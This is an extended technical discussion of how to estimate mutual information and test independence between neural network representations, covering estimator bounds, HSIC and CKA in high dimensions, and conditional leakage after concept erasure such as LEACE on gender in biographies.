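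Language models have discrete inputs. If a researcher draws from 10,000 equally likely prompts and every prompt produces a different state in each of two layers, the mutual information between the layers is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, whether or not the model has learned anything. A single direction may also take a different value for every prompt if measured precisely enough. Two such directions would share the full 13.3 bits, even if their scatter plot looked like random noise. An estimator that gives a value near zero for them has in effect ignored small differences between values. This is usually sensible, but the result then depends on how finely the estimator distinguishes nearby values.

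Some researchers make the precision explicit by adding noise. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, derive the exact answer for a simple case. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus uniform noise between −ε and ε, then

I(X; Y) = ε − ln(2ε) nats for ε < ½, and 1/(4ε) nats for larger ε.

The mutual information is 6.91 nats for ε = 0.0005, 2.35 for ε = 0.05 and 0.05 for ε = 5. Changing the noise level can therefore produce almost any answer, so researchers should choose it before seeing the result, ideally based on how precisely the next layer, or an attacker, could read the representation.

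Binning, which replaces each activation with the interval it falls into, has a similar effect. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that with m bins per neuron and d neurons, the estimate can't exceed d · log m, so it is always zero with a single bin. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) discusses earlier studies that used binning and found that information about the input fell during training. The true value was infinite or constant, so it can't have fallen. A binned estimate mostly measures clustering, because it falls when different inputs produce activations close enough to share a bin.

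*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that many studies add noise only for the measurement. Their results then describe a noisier network than the one people use. *Information Bottleneck* avoids this problem by studying networks that store activations at low precision, whose mutual information it can calculate exactly.

### Estimators offered as upper bounds

Several estimators do provide upper bounds, but only with extra knowledge. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) gives one that looks very much like InfoNCE:

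I(X; Y) ≤ E[(1/K) Σᵢ ln( p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / ((1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ p(yᵢ | xⱼ)) )].

The true pair no longer appears in the denominator, so the estimate is not capped at ln K. However, the formula replaces the learned critic with p(y | x), the exact distribution of Y for each value of X. Researchers who compare two representations inside a network don't normally know this distribution.

*CLUB* (2020) proposes an upper bound that also needs p(y | x):

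I(X; Y) ≤ E_true[ln p(y | x)] − E_shuffled[ln p(y | x)].

When the conditional distribution p(y | x) is unknown, CLUB trains a network q(y | x) to approximate it. *CLUB* notes that the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. It remains an upper bound if the joint distribution implied by q is closer to the true joint distribution than to the product of the marginals. Checking this condition directly requires knowing the true joint distribution.

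An "upper bound" of zero from this method is unreliable evidence that X and Y are separate, because it can result from q failing to learn how Y depends on X. If q gives the same prediction for every x, the two averages are equal and the bound is zero, however much information X and Y share. This would happen with the rare key if the training sample contained no shared keys, and with encrypted messages if q couldn't decipher them.

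McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(Y) and H(Y | X) separately and subtracting the second from the first. Each estimate is a predictive model's loss, which in expectation is an upper bound on the true entropy. They note that the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound in either direction. An upper bound on mutual information would require a lower bound on H(Y | X), which means proving that no model could ever predict Y from X much better than current models do, a task they compare to proving that superintelligence can't exist.

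McAllester and Stratos's method gave 104.2 nats for the Gaussian data, where the true value was 106.3. It also estimated that pairs of related news articles share 120 bits. For shuffled articles and shuffled translations, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. These errors are more than twice the one bit that a balanced yes-or-no label contains, although McAllester and Stratos present these estimates as evidence that the method can also handle small values. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker on tweets established a leak of at least 0.010 bits, which an error of this size would hide.

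A real upper bound is possible if engineers build the noise into the network. Suppose the network clips a number to lie between −c and c, then adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ before anything else can read it. By a standard result on noisy channels, the noisy number can share at most

½ · log₂(1 + c²/σ²) bits

with anything computed from the input before the noise was added. If c is a tenth of σ, this is 0.007 bits. The bound holds for every distribution of inputs, so it also covers triggers. The cost is that the rest of the network can hardly use the number either. An attacker who can run the same input 100 times and average the results would raise the limit to 0.5 bits.

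### The July 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information. They drew artificial data from simple distributions whose mutual information can be calculated with a formula, and made some of them harder to estimate by passing each variable through an invertible function, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. They also paired real images that belonged to the same class but were otherwise unrelated. If the class can be determined from each image, the mutual information between the paired images equals the entropy of the class, which is ln 10 = 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes.

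The seven estimators include MINE, InfoNCE, and KSG, a much older method that uses the distances between neighbouring points. MINDE-C uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The table shows average errors in nats. The artificial tests used 10,000 samples. The image representations were 16-number summaries that a trained network computed from CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
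|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated Gaussian | 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Correlated Gaussian | 10 | 3.79 | 3.88 | 3.89 | 2.28 |
| Rare event channel | 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Rare event channel | 10 | 6.43 | 6.80 | 6.27 | 4.28 |
| Image representations | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Of these tests, the rare event channel is the most similar to the rare key. One uninformative outcome accounts for most cases, and most of the shared information comes from the rest. At 3 nats of mutual information, MINE's error on this channel was 20 times its error on Gaussian data. Foresti and colleagues argue that the data cause this larger error, because even an estimator that scored every pair perfectly would give an unreliable average when a few pairs contribute so much to it.

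No estimator was best in every test. KSG was accurate and needed little computation for variables with few dimensions. The diffusion methods did better when the true mutual information was large. On Gaussian data with 64 dimensions per variable and a true value of 128 nats, the diffusion method MINDE-C estimated 99.6 nats, MINE 9.5 and InfoNCE 6.2. But when Foresti and colleagues transformed each coordinate to have a uniform distribution, which doesn't change the mutual information, MINDE-C's estimate fell to 50.1. With 100 samples of the Gaussian data and a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C's average estimate was far too high, at 360.

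The image results are the most relevant to neural representations. MINE and InfoNCE failed on the raw CIFAR-10 pixels, but they were accurate on the network's representations, with errors of at most 0.03 nats on those with 16 numbers and 0.05 nats on those with 512. The task was easy in one respect, because the network had already extracted from each photograph exactly the kind of information that the pairs shared.

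In the same test, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator called WKL apparently returned zero every time. Its error was 0.00 when the images were independent, but 0.50, 1.00, 1.50, 2.00 and 2.30 for true values of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3 nats. WKL had worked well on several of the continuous artificial datasets. A researcher who checked it only on shuffled pairs would have trusted it and then concluded that any two of these representations were independent.

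The benchmark provides little evidence about how well estimators measure small leaks. The smallest nonzero mutual information in the image tests was 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), about 70 times the leak that Elazar and Goldberg's attacker established. An error of 0.05 nats is negligible in this benchmark but seven times as large as that leak.

### When the dependence has few dimensions

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) make the best case for neural estimators in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They argue that the number of samples needed depends on how many dimensions the shared information has, even when the representations have many more. In one test, they passed 10 pairs of correlated numbers through fixed random networks to produce two 500-dimensional vectors that share 4 bits of information. Their procedure recovered this value almost exactly from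 256 samples.

The procedure adds several checks to an estimator such as InfoNCE. During training, it estimates mutual information on both the training data and held-out data. The held-out value rises, then falls once the critic begins to memorise the training data, so the procedure stops at the peak and takes the training value from that point. It also compresses each representation to a few numbers before comparing them, and increases that number until the estimate stops rising.

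The next step checks whether the estimate depends on the sample size. The procedure splits the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeats the estimate on each part. If the estimates change along a straight line as the parts get smaller, the procedure extends the line back to estimate the value for unlimited data, with a confidence interval. If they don't, it reports that it can't give an estimate.

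Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this procedure on pairs of handwritten digits with the same label, one rotated and rescaled and the other covered in noise. The pairs share at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and with 16,384 samples the procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. On a standard collection of 40 artificial datasets, it generally matched or beat ordinary InfoNCE. It also gives a confidence interval, which is a clear improvement on the single number most estimators provide.

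The estimates were much worse when the same 4 bits were spread over more dimensions. With 100 pairs of correlated numbers, each contributing 0.04 bits, the estimator recovered only part of the total even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs at 0.008 bits each, the estimate remained far too low. The theory for Gaussian data suggests that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of shared dimensions, so going from 10 to 500 dimensions would take 2,500 times as many samples.

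They write that the procedure signals failure in such cases because the results no longer follow a straight line. That should work when the estimate is still rising with sample size. But they found that the estimates stay near zero below a certain number of samples. A flat line at zero is also straight, so a dependence too weak to detect could pass the check and be estimated as zero with a narrow interval. A rare key missing from the sample would have the same effect.

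Abdelaleem and colleagues stress that their estimates never significantly exceeded the true value, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor problem that more data will solve. That view is reasonable for scientists who want to avoid reporting a relationship that doesn't exist, but not for anyone testing a claim that two representations share no information.

Smoothness assumptions can in principle turn an estimate into an upper bound. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites a result for sufficiently regular distributions of bounded variables. With n samples, d dimensions and a critic with k neurons, the error is at most of the order of

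d^(1/2) · k^(−1/2) + d^(3/2) · (log k)⁷ · n^(−1/2).

If the assumption holds, the true value can't exceed the estimate by more than this amount. But going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 multiplies the second term by 1,000, and offsetting that would take a million times as many samples. The guarantee is therefore most useful for low-dimensional representations, where researchers can also do well without a neural network. For example, each of the two seabed encodings is a single number measured at 1,223 points, so a nearest-neighbour method such as KSG would be a natural choice for estimating their mutual information.

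For larger representations, a more practical check is to plant a known dependence of the smallest size that would matter and see whether the estimator finds it. This requires running the estimator many times, which now takes much less time. In *InfoAtlas*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a wide variety of artificial datasets so that it can estimate mutual information for a new dataset without further training. On eight standard problems with 5,000 samples each, its largest error was 0.25 nats. Each estimate took 0.09 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for MINE, so a thousand runs would take a minute and a half instead of about seven hours. This speed also makes such an estimator practical as the statistic in a permutation test.

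InfoAtlas handles at most 20 dimensions directly. For larger vectors it averages over random low-dimensional projections, and Hu and colleagues warn that this can miss rare but informative directions. If the shared information lies along one direction out of 512, a random five-dimensional projection captures about 1 per cent of that direction's variance on average. The dependence planted in the test data should therefore be as concentrated or as spread out as the one the researcher is worried about.

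## Kernel independence tests on high-dimensional data

Researchers can test whether two representations are dependent without estimating how many bits they share. A simpler tool is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005. Simai and colleagues used it to find information about race in tweet representations. However, when the representations have many dimensions, standard HSIC tests often miss nonlinear relationships, even if one vector completely determines the other.

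### From covariance to HSIC

HSIC checks whether functions of X correlate with functions of Y, using a long list of functions at once. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be functions of X, usually called features, and let ψ₁, ψ₂, … be features of Y. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y:

HSIC(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(φᵢ(X), ψⱼ(Y))².

Suppose again that X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². If the only features are X and Y themselves, HSIC is the squared covariance, which is zero. Now let the features record which value each variable takes. X has three such features, one each for −1, 0 and 1, and Y has two. The two covariances that involve X = 0 are 2/9 and −2/9, and the other four are 1/9 or −1/9, so

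HSIC = 2 · (2/9)² + 4 · (1/9)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148.

Continuous variables need far more features than anyone could write out. A kernel makes this unnecessary. It is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two points are, and it equals the sum of φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over all the features. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2γ²),

which corresponds to an infinite list of features. The bandwidth γ determines how close two points must be to count as similar. Researchers often set it to the median distance between points in the sample, a rule called the median heuristic.

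For n pairs of representations, let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between the X values and L the same matrix for the Y values. Let H be the matrix that subtracts row and column averages, H = I − 11ᵀ/n. The usual estimate is

trace(KHLH) / n².

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can be estimated by multiplying each pair of inputs' centred similarity in X by their centred similarity in Y, then averaging over all pairs. The estimate is large when inputs that are close together in X also tend to be close together in Y.

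The kernels determine which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never have the same average features. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when X and Y are independent. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) gives two examples of characteristic kernels, the Gaussian kernel and a kernel built from ordinary distances. The second leads to distance covariance, which Székely and colleagues developed separately in 2007. The linear kernel x · x′ is not characteristic because its only features are the coordinates themselves.

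HSIC also provides a lower bound on mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the product of the two kernels never exceeds 1, then

I(X; Y) ≥ ½ · HSIC(X, Y) nats.

In the Y = X² example, this lower bound on mutual information is 0.074 nats (0.11 bits), while the true value is 0.918 bits. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC can't exceed 1, so the bound can't exceed half a nat. A small HSIC therefore doesn't rule out a large amount of shared information.

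### A permutation test on six observations

An estimate of HSIC is nearly always above zero, even for independent variables, because sample covariances are rarely exactly zero and squaring makes them positive. A permutation test shows how large the estimate would be by chance. It keeps the X values in place, repeatedly shuffles the Y values and recalculates the estimate each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an estimate at least as large as the original.

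Suppose a researcher has two observations at each value of X:

X: −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Y: 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

With the features that record each value, the estimate is again 0.148. The two zeros of Y can be placed in 15 ways. In three of them, both zeros fall on the same value of X and the estimate is 0.148. In the other 12, it is 0.037. The p-value is therefore 3/15 = 0.20, so the test does not reject independence at the 5 per cent level, even though X determines Y completely. No ordering of these six values could give a smaller p-value. With three observations at each value of X, there are 84 arrangements, three of which give the original estimate, and the p-value falls to 0.036.

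Larger samples have too many orderings to list, so researchers draw a few hundred shuffles at random and count the original pairing as one of them. If X and Y are independent, the original pairing is no more likely than any other, so its estimate ranks in the top 5 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time. This limit on false alarms holds for any sample size and any number of dimensions, even if the statistic is useless, such as a random number generated without using the data.

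A test that controls false alarms may therefore still be unable to detect dependence. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual way to measure a test's power. Researchers choose a distribution in which X and Y are dependent, then repeatedly draw n pairs from it and run the test. The power is the share of runs in which the test rejects independence, and it applies only to that distribution and sample size. To show that a dependence is smaller than some tolerance, researchers need an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least that large.

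The guarantee about false alarms also assumes independent observations. Neighbouring points on the seabed and sentences from the same document are not independent. Shuffling them individually destroys patterns unrelated to the relation between X and Y, which can make an ordinary estimate look extreme.

Permutation tests also take time because they recalculate the estimate for every shuffle. Laumann, Liu and Barahona (2026), in *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test*, avoid shuffling by using a modified statistic that approximately follows a normal distribution when the variables are independent. Their test ran 25 to 60 times faster than permutation tests on data with up to 500 dimensions per variable. Its power was about the same, so it still misses dependence about as often.

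### Why the test becomes linear in high dimensions

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, found a serious weakness in both HSIC and distance covariance. When the vectors have far more dimensions than there are samples, both estimates are approximately proportional to

Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)²,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are single coordinates of X and Y. A test designed to find every kind of dependence then finds only the linear kind.

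The reason is that distances become almost equal. If X has p independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between two points averages 2p. Its standard deviation, as a share of that average, is √(2/p). This is 63 per cent for 5 dimensions, 26 per cent for 30 and only 2 per cent for 4,096. Over such a narrow range, a smooth curve such as the Gaussian kernel is nearly a straight line, so the similarity of two points is approximately a constant minus a multiple of

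‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x · x′.

The first two terms each depend on only one of the points, so centring removes them. Only x · x′ remains, which is the linear kernel.

The theorem requires that the variances of the coordinates stay between fixed limits and that the coordinates within each vector not depend on each other too strongly, or the distances would not become equal. As the number of dimensions grows, the sample size n must stay fixed or grow much more slowly. For example, if each coordinate depends only on a few neighbours, n² only needs to be small compared with the number of dimensions.

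Studies of neural networks often fall outside these conditions. With 4,096 dimensions, n² equals the number of dimensions at only 64 samples, and researchers often have thousands of samples. The kernel is still nearly linear, because the spread of distances doesn't depend on the sample size, but a large sample may make the small nonlinear part detectable.

Zhu and colleagues simulated several relationships in which X completely determines Y but every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Y. They repeated each test 5,000 times. The table shows the power of each test with 60 samples. A test that detects nothing would have a power of about 5 per cent.

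| Relationship | Dimensions | Distance covariance | HSIC, Gaussian kernel | HSIC, Laplacian kernel | Component-wise HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yⱼ = xⱼ² | 5 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| yⱼ = xⱼ² | 30 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 77.9 | 100 |
| yⱼ = xⱼ², correlated coordinates | 30 | 82.4 | 91.8 | 100 | 100 |
| yⱼ = log\|xⱼ\| | 5 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 99.7 | 100 |
| yⱼ = log\|xⱼ\| | 30 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 21.7 | 100 |

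In the versions with independent coordinates, the vectors share six times as much information in 30 dimensions as in 5, yet the three standard tests have less power. The Laplacian kernel, which decays with distance instead of squared distance, does better than the Gaussian but also loses power as the dimension grows.

The row with correlated coordinates suggests what to check in a real network. For normally distributed vectors, the relative spread of squared distances is √(2/D), where

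D = (sum of the variances along the principal directions)² / (sum of their squares).

This effective number of dimensions, D, equals p when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For the correlated X in the table, D is about 11 instead of 30, which helps explain why the tests kept more of their power. The states of a language model may have thousands of coordinates but a much smaller D, so we can't predict how badly HSIC will perform from the number of coordinates alone.

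### Noise dimensions and fair comparisons

Linear dependence also becomes harder to detect when most coordinates are noise. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between dimensions should keep the mutual information constant, because otherwise a researcher can make power rise or fall by changing the example. They gave two sets of normally distributed variables a fixed number of correlations and added independent coordinates. The power of a test based on distance correlation, a rescaled distance covariance, fell as the dimension grew. Removing the bias from the estimate made it more accurate but did not restore the power.

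They explain why an accurate estimate is not enough by analysing a closely related problem, telling apart two distributions. The kernel measure for this problem is the maximum mean discrepancy, and HSIC is its square when the two distributions are those of true pairs and shuffled pairs. Suppose two normal distributions differ by one standard deviation along a single direction. The information that separates them, their Kullback–Leibler divergence, is half a nat in any number of dimensions. With a bandwidth close to the median heuristic, their squared discrepancy is approximately

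1 / (e · (d + 2)),

which is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. The error of the estimate is no larger in 1,000 dimensions than in 10, but the quantity itself is now much closer to zero. A bandwidth that is too small makes it shrink exponentially.

Raw HSIC values are hard to interpret because extra noise dimensions alone can reduce them. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) treats values closer to zero as a sign of greater independence. That may be reasonable when the kernels and representations stay the same, but it can mislead when comparing layers of different widths.

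### Testing one coordinate at a time

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to calculate HSIC for each coordinate of X with each coordinate of Y and add the results:

Σᵢ Σⱼ HSIC(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Each comparison involves only two numbers, so distances still vary widely and the kernel stays sensitive to curved relationships. This test had 100 per cent power in every row of the table. It loses a little power when the dependence is linear and the variables are normal. Zhu and colleagues prove that the standardised signal falls by at most about 21 per cent in this case for the version based on distance covariance.

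These simulations favour the remedy, because every yⱼ depends on exactly one coordinate of X. The remedy can miss dependence that involves several coordinates jointly. For example, the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips is independent of each flip, so the component-wise sum is zero, even though the two flips together determine the result. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on the pair of flips would easily detect this dependence, because it works well in so few dimensions.

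The result also depends on the choice of axes. In the Othello example, the colour of a disc is c = s · t, where s and t are 1 or −1 and record whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A component-wise test of c against s and t finds nothing if all four combinations are equally likely. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is u = (s + t)/√2, and

u² = 1 + c.

A component-wise test can miss a feature such as colour on one set of axes and detect it after the axes are rotated. Ordinary HSIC with a Gaussian kernel gives the same answer for both sets of axes, because rotation doesn't change distances. A researcher who tests single neurons is therefore assuming that the network stores information along the neurons' axes. Testing every pair of coordinates also takes a lot of computation, since two vectors of 4,096 numbers have almost 17 million pairs.

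Yao, Zhang and Shao (2016), in *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance*, defend pairwise tests for a related problem, detecting any dependence among the coordinates of one vector. They acknowledge that such tests can miss dependence that involves three or more variables at once, but argue for looking for simple relationships first. In their simulations, tests that targeted joint dependence offered little advantage when there were many dimensions. This is a good argument for starting with pairs when the goal is to find a dependence, but weaker support for a claim that none exists, because a network can easily compute an exclusive-or, which pairwise tests can miss.

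Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no test with a fixed sample size can detect every kind of dependence between high-dimensional vectors. The rare shared key example leads to the same conclusion.

### Kernels learned on separate data

Researchers who can't test for every kind of dependence can use part of their data to choose which kinds to test for. Xu and colleagues do this by training two neural networks, f for X and g for Y, and applying a Gaussian kernel to their outputs. They mix in a small amount of a Gaussian kernel on the original vectors, which keeps the combined kernel characteristic.

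Training maximises the estimated ratio

HSIC / σ,

where σ measures how much the estimate varies between samples. For large samples this ratio largely determines the power. Maximising HSIC itself gave weaker tests on all their problems, because a kernel can produce a high value that is also very noisy. After training, they fix the kernels and run a permutation test on data that the networks haven't seen. Without this separation, the kernels could pick up chance patterns in the test data and cause false alarms.

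One dataset shows how noise dimensions affect the tests. One coordinate of X and one coordinate of Y have a correlation of 0.5 in half of the samples and −0.5 in the other half. Their overall covariance is zero, but their squares have a correlation of 0.25. The other coordinates are independent noise. With four dimensions, HSIC with the median heuristic reliably detected the dependence in reasonably large samples, but it was unreliable with 10 and 15. The learned kernels needed far fewer test samples. With 50 dimensions divided between X and Y, they had almost perfect power on larger test sets. On test sets of 100 samples, their power fell only slightly as the dimension increased.

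The learned methods needed much more data for training, however. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 training samples for up to 30 dimensions in total and 100,000 for 40 and 50, plus 2,000 for validation. In a separate comparison, every method had the same total amount of data. Standard kernels, which can use all of it for the test, beat some of the learned methods on small datasets, but the learned methods did better on large ones.

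The false alarm rate of the learned HSIC test was between 4.3 and 6.2 per cent across 400 tests on each dataset, close to the intended 5 per cent. Xu and colleagues also ran permutation tests with critics trained with InfoNCE, a mutual information estimator. These worked well on many problems, but the learned HSIC test was generally more powerful on the hardest ones.

Tuning the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel takes less computation and is sometimes enough. It worked reasonably well on a simple wave-shaped relationship between two numbers, but did poorly at detecting the relation between a simulated rat's head direction and the activity of eight of its grid cells, neurons that respond to the animal's location. Xu and colleagues conclude that no Gaussian kernel on the raw measurements suits that problem. Another option is to combine several kernels, although *DUAL* (2025) found that adding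 more doesn't always increase power and proposed learning a diverse set instead.

If a test with a learned kernel fails to reject independence, the networks may not have learned the right features. Xu and colleagues give the example of two variables that share only their fifteenth decimal digit. That digit changes a million billion times between 0 and 1, so gradual training would be very unlikely to find the dependence. Researchers can detect less extreme failures by planting a known dependence in the data and repeating both the training and the test.

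### CKA is a similarity score

Many papers that compare neural networks report centred kernel alignment (CKA), which divides HSIC by its value for each representation with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it is useful for checking whether two networks arrange the same inputs similarly. Two representations can arrange the inputs differently even when each completely determines the other.

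Linear CKA is zero for X and X² in the example above. Characteristic kernels can detect this dependence in low dimensions, but Zhu and colleagues' theorem also applies to normalised measures. They show that in high dimensions the squared distance correlation approaches the RV coefficient, another name for linear CKA.

CKA can also be high when the representations are independent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives the average CKA after randomly shuffling m inputs:

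average CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (m − 1),

where PR, the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions calculated from the centred kernel matrix. Suppose X and Y each contain 4,096 independent normal numbers and a researcher has 1,000 inputs. With a linear kernel both participation ratios are about 800, so the expected CKA is about 0.8 even though the vectors have nothing in common. With 100,000 inputs it would be about 0.04. Real representations often have fewer effective dimensions, which lowers the chance value, but a raw CKA score means little without it.

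*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling to correct similarity scores in research on whether different models converge on similar representations. If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, the procedure recalculates that maximum for every shuffle, because the highest of many scores is higher by chance than a typical one. With 200 shuffles, the correction for linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. A score above the corrected threshold is evidence of dependence, but two representations with a strong nonlinear relationship could still score below it.

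Averaging normalised HSIC can also hide dependence. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) calculates the score for every pair of features in a representation and reports the average as a proxy for independence. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. If two features were exact copies and all the rest were independent, the true average would be only 0.000002.

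## Two representations of the same input

Averaging over inputs can hide dependence too. Two representations may look unrelated across a whole dataset and still be closely related within each part of it. The opposite also happens, when two representations share information only because both respond to the topic of the prompt. Statisticians handle both cases with conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when, for every value of Z,

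P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z) · P(Y = y | Z = z).

The matching measure is the conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z),

which is zero exactly when this condition holds.

### Gender within a profession

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) erased gender from BERT representations of online biographies of surgeons and nurses. About 85 per cent of the surgeons were men and 91 per cent of the nurses were women. They measured overall gender leakage with a linear probe trained on all 21,145 training biographies, and leakage within each profession with a separate linear probe for that profession. The leakage score is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of men and the share of women that the probe classifies correctly. The score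 is 0 per cent at chance and 100 per cent for perfect prediction.

All the edited representations in the table, including LEACE's, had an overall linear leakage below 10 per cent. But after LEACE, the leakage within a profession was 95.1 per cent, which means a balanced accuracy of 97.5 per cent. Other methods also left leakage within professions, to different degrees. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses, while KRaM trains a network to spread out the representations of people of the same gender.

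| Representation | Profession accuracy (%) | Linear gender leakage within a profession (%) | Nonlinear gender leakage overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| LEACE | 76.6 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| INLP | 71.7 | 77.6 | 93.6 |
| Obliviator | 75.1 | 86.4 | 93.4 |
| KRaM | 68.2 | 58.7 | 76.6 |

Obliviator left more information here than in Akbari and colleagues' tests, probably because Pont and Garth chose the settings that best preserved information about the profession while keeping linear leakage under the limit.

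Two variables can share no information overall but share some once a third is known. Suppose there are equal numbers of male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses. A representation holds one number r, which is 1 for male surgeons and female nurses and −1 for everybody else. Half of the men and half of the women have r = 1, so r and gender share 0 bits. But among surgeons, r = 1 means a man, and among nurses it means a woman. Anyone who knows the profession can read the gender from r, so the conditional mutual information between r and gender given profession is 1 bit.

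In the real biographies, gender and profession are related, and then the cancellation doesn't even need opposite encodings. Let p be 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and let g be 1 for men and −1 for women. The professions are equally large, 90 per cent of surgeons are men and 90 per cent of nurses are women. If the original representation is the pair (p, g), LEACE removes whatever a linear regression on g can predict. The second coordinate becomes 0 and the first becomes

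r = p − 0.8g.

The value is 0.2 for male surgeons, 1.8 for female surgeons, −1.8 for male nurses and −0.2 for female nurses. The average is 0 for both men and women, so a logistic regression fitted to everyone predicts gender no better than a constant guess. Among surgeons alone, a cut-off at 1 separates the men from the women perfectly.

This follows from a general identity:

Cov(r, g) = E[Cov(r, g | p)] + Cov(E[r | p], E[g | p]).

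The last term is nonzero whenever the professions differ both in their average r and in their share of men. If the total is zero, the first term must then be nonzero too. A representation that keeps linear information about profession therefore can't have zero covariance with gender both overall and within professions. Results from Pont and Garth's own method, which tries to disentangle profession and gender before erasure, are consistent with this. Combined with LEACE, the method raised profession accuracy to 94.7 per cent, but leakage within a profession was still 95.8 per cent.

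The method did better on online comments. The task there was to detect toxicity, and the concept to hide was whether a comment mentioned gender or sexual orientation. Linear leakage within the toxic and non-toxic groups fell from 33.4 per cent with LEACE alone to 10.2 per cent with both methods. But a nonlinear probe measured 37.8 per cent leakage with both methods, slightly more than the 36.0 per cent with LEACE alone.

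### A shared topic

Now suppose that half of all prompts are about chemistry and half about history. Two representations each hold one bit that reports the topic correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = 1 + 0.82 · log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 · log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.32 bits.

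This shared information is about 32 times the leak shown by the 56 per cent accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's attacker. But among chemistry prompts alone, the second bit is right 90 per cent of the time whether the first is right or wrong, so the two representations share no information once the topic is known.

The result that matters depends on the purpose of the isolation claim. If the claim is meant to reassure people that nobody can infer one representation from the other, 0.32 bits is a leak, even though the topic explains it. The claim also has to hold given whatever an attacker already knows. Someone reading a biography usually knows the person's profession, so the 95 per cent figure is more relevant than the one below 10 per cent.

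An unconditional independence test is too strict for the claim that a network computes two things by separate routes, because nearly any two parts of a language model will respond to the topic, language or length of a prompt. Independence given those properties is better evidence of separate routes, but it still doesn't show what changing one of the representations would do.

If Z is the complete prompt, the claim is trivially true, because a fixed network computes both representations from the prompt. Given the prompt, each is a constant, and constants are always independent. If Z is a consequence of the two representations, such as the model's answer, conditioning on it can create dependence where there was none. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, but once their exclusive-or is known, either flip determines the other. Topic or length is therefore a better choice for Z than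 the model's answer.

### Why no test works for every distribution

With two topics, a researcher can test each topic separately. Testing is much harder when Z is continuous, such as a score for how technical a prompt is. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test then works without assumptions about the data. Suppose a test rejects conditional independence at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which it holds. Then, whatever the sample size, the test also rejects at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence fails, which is no better than rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time.

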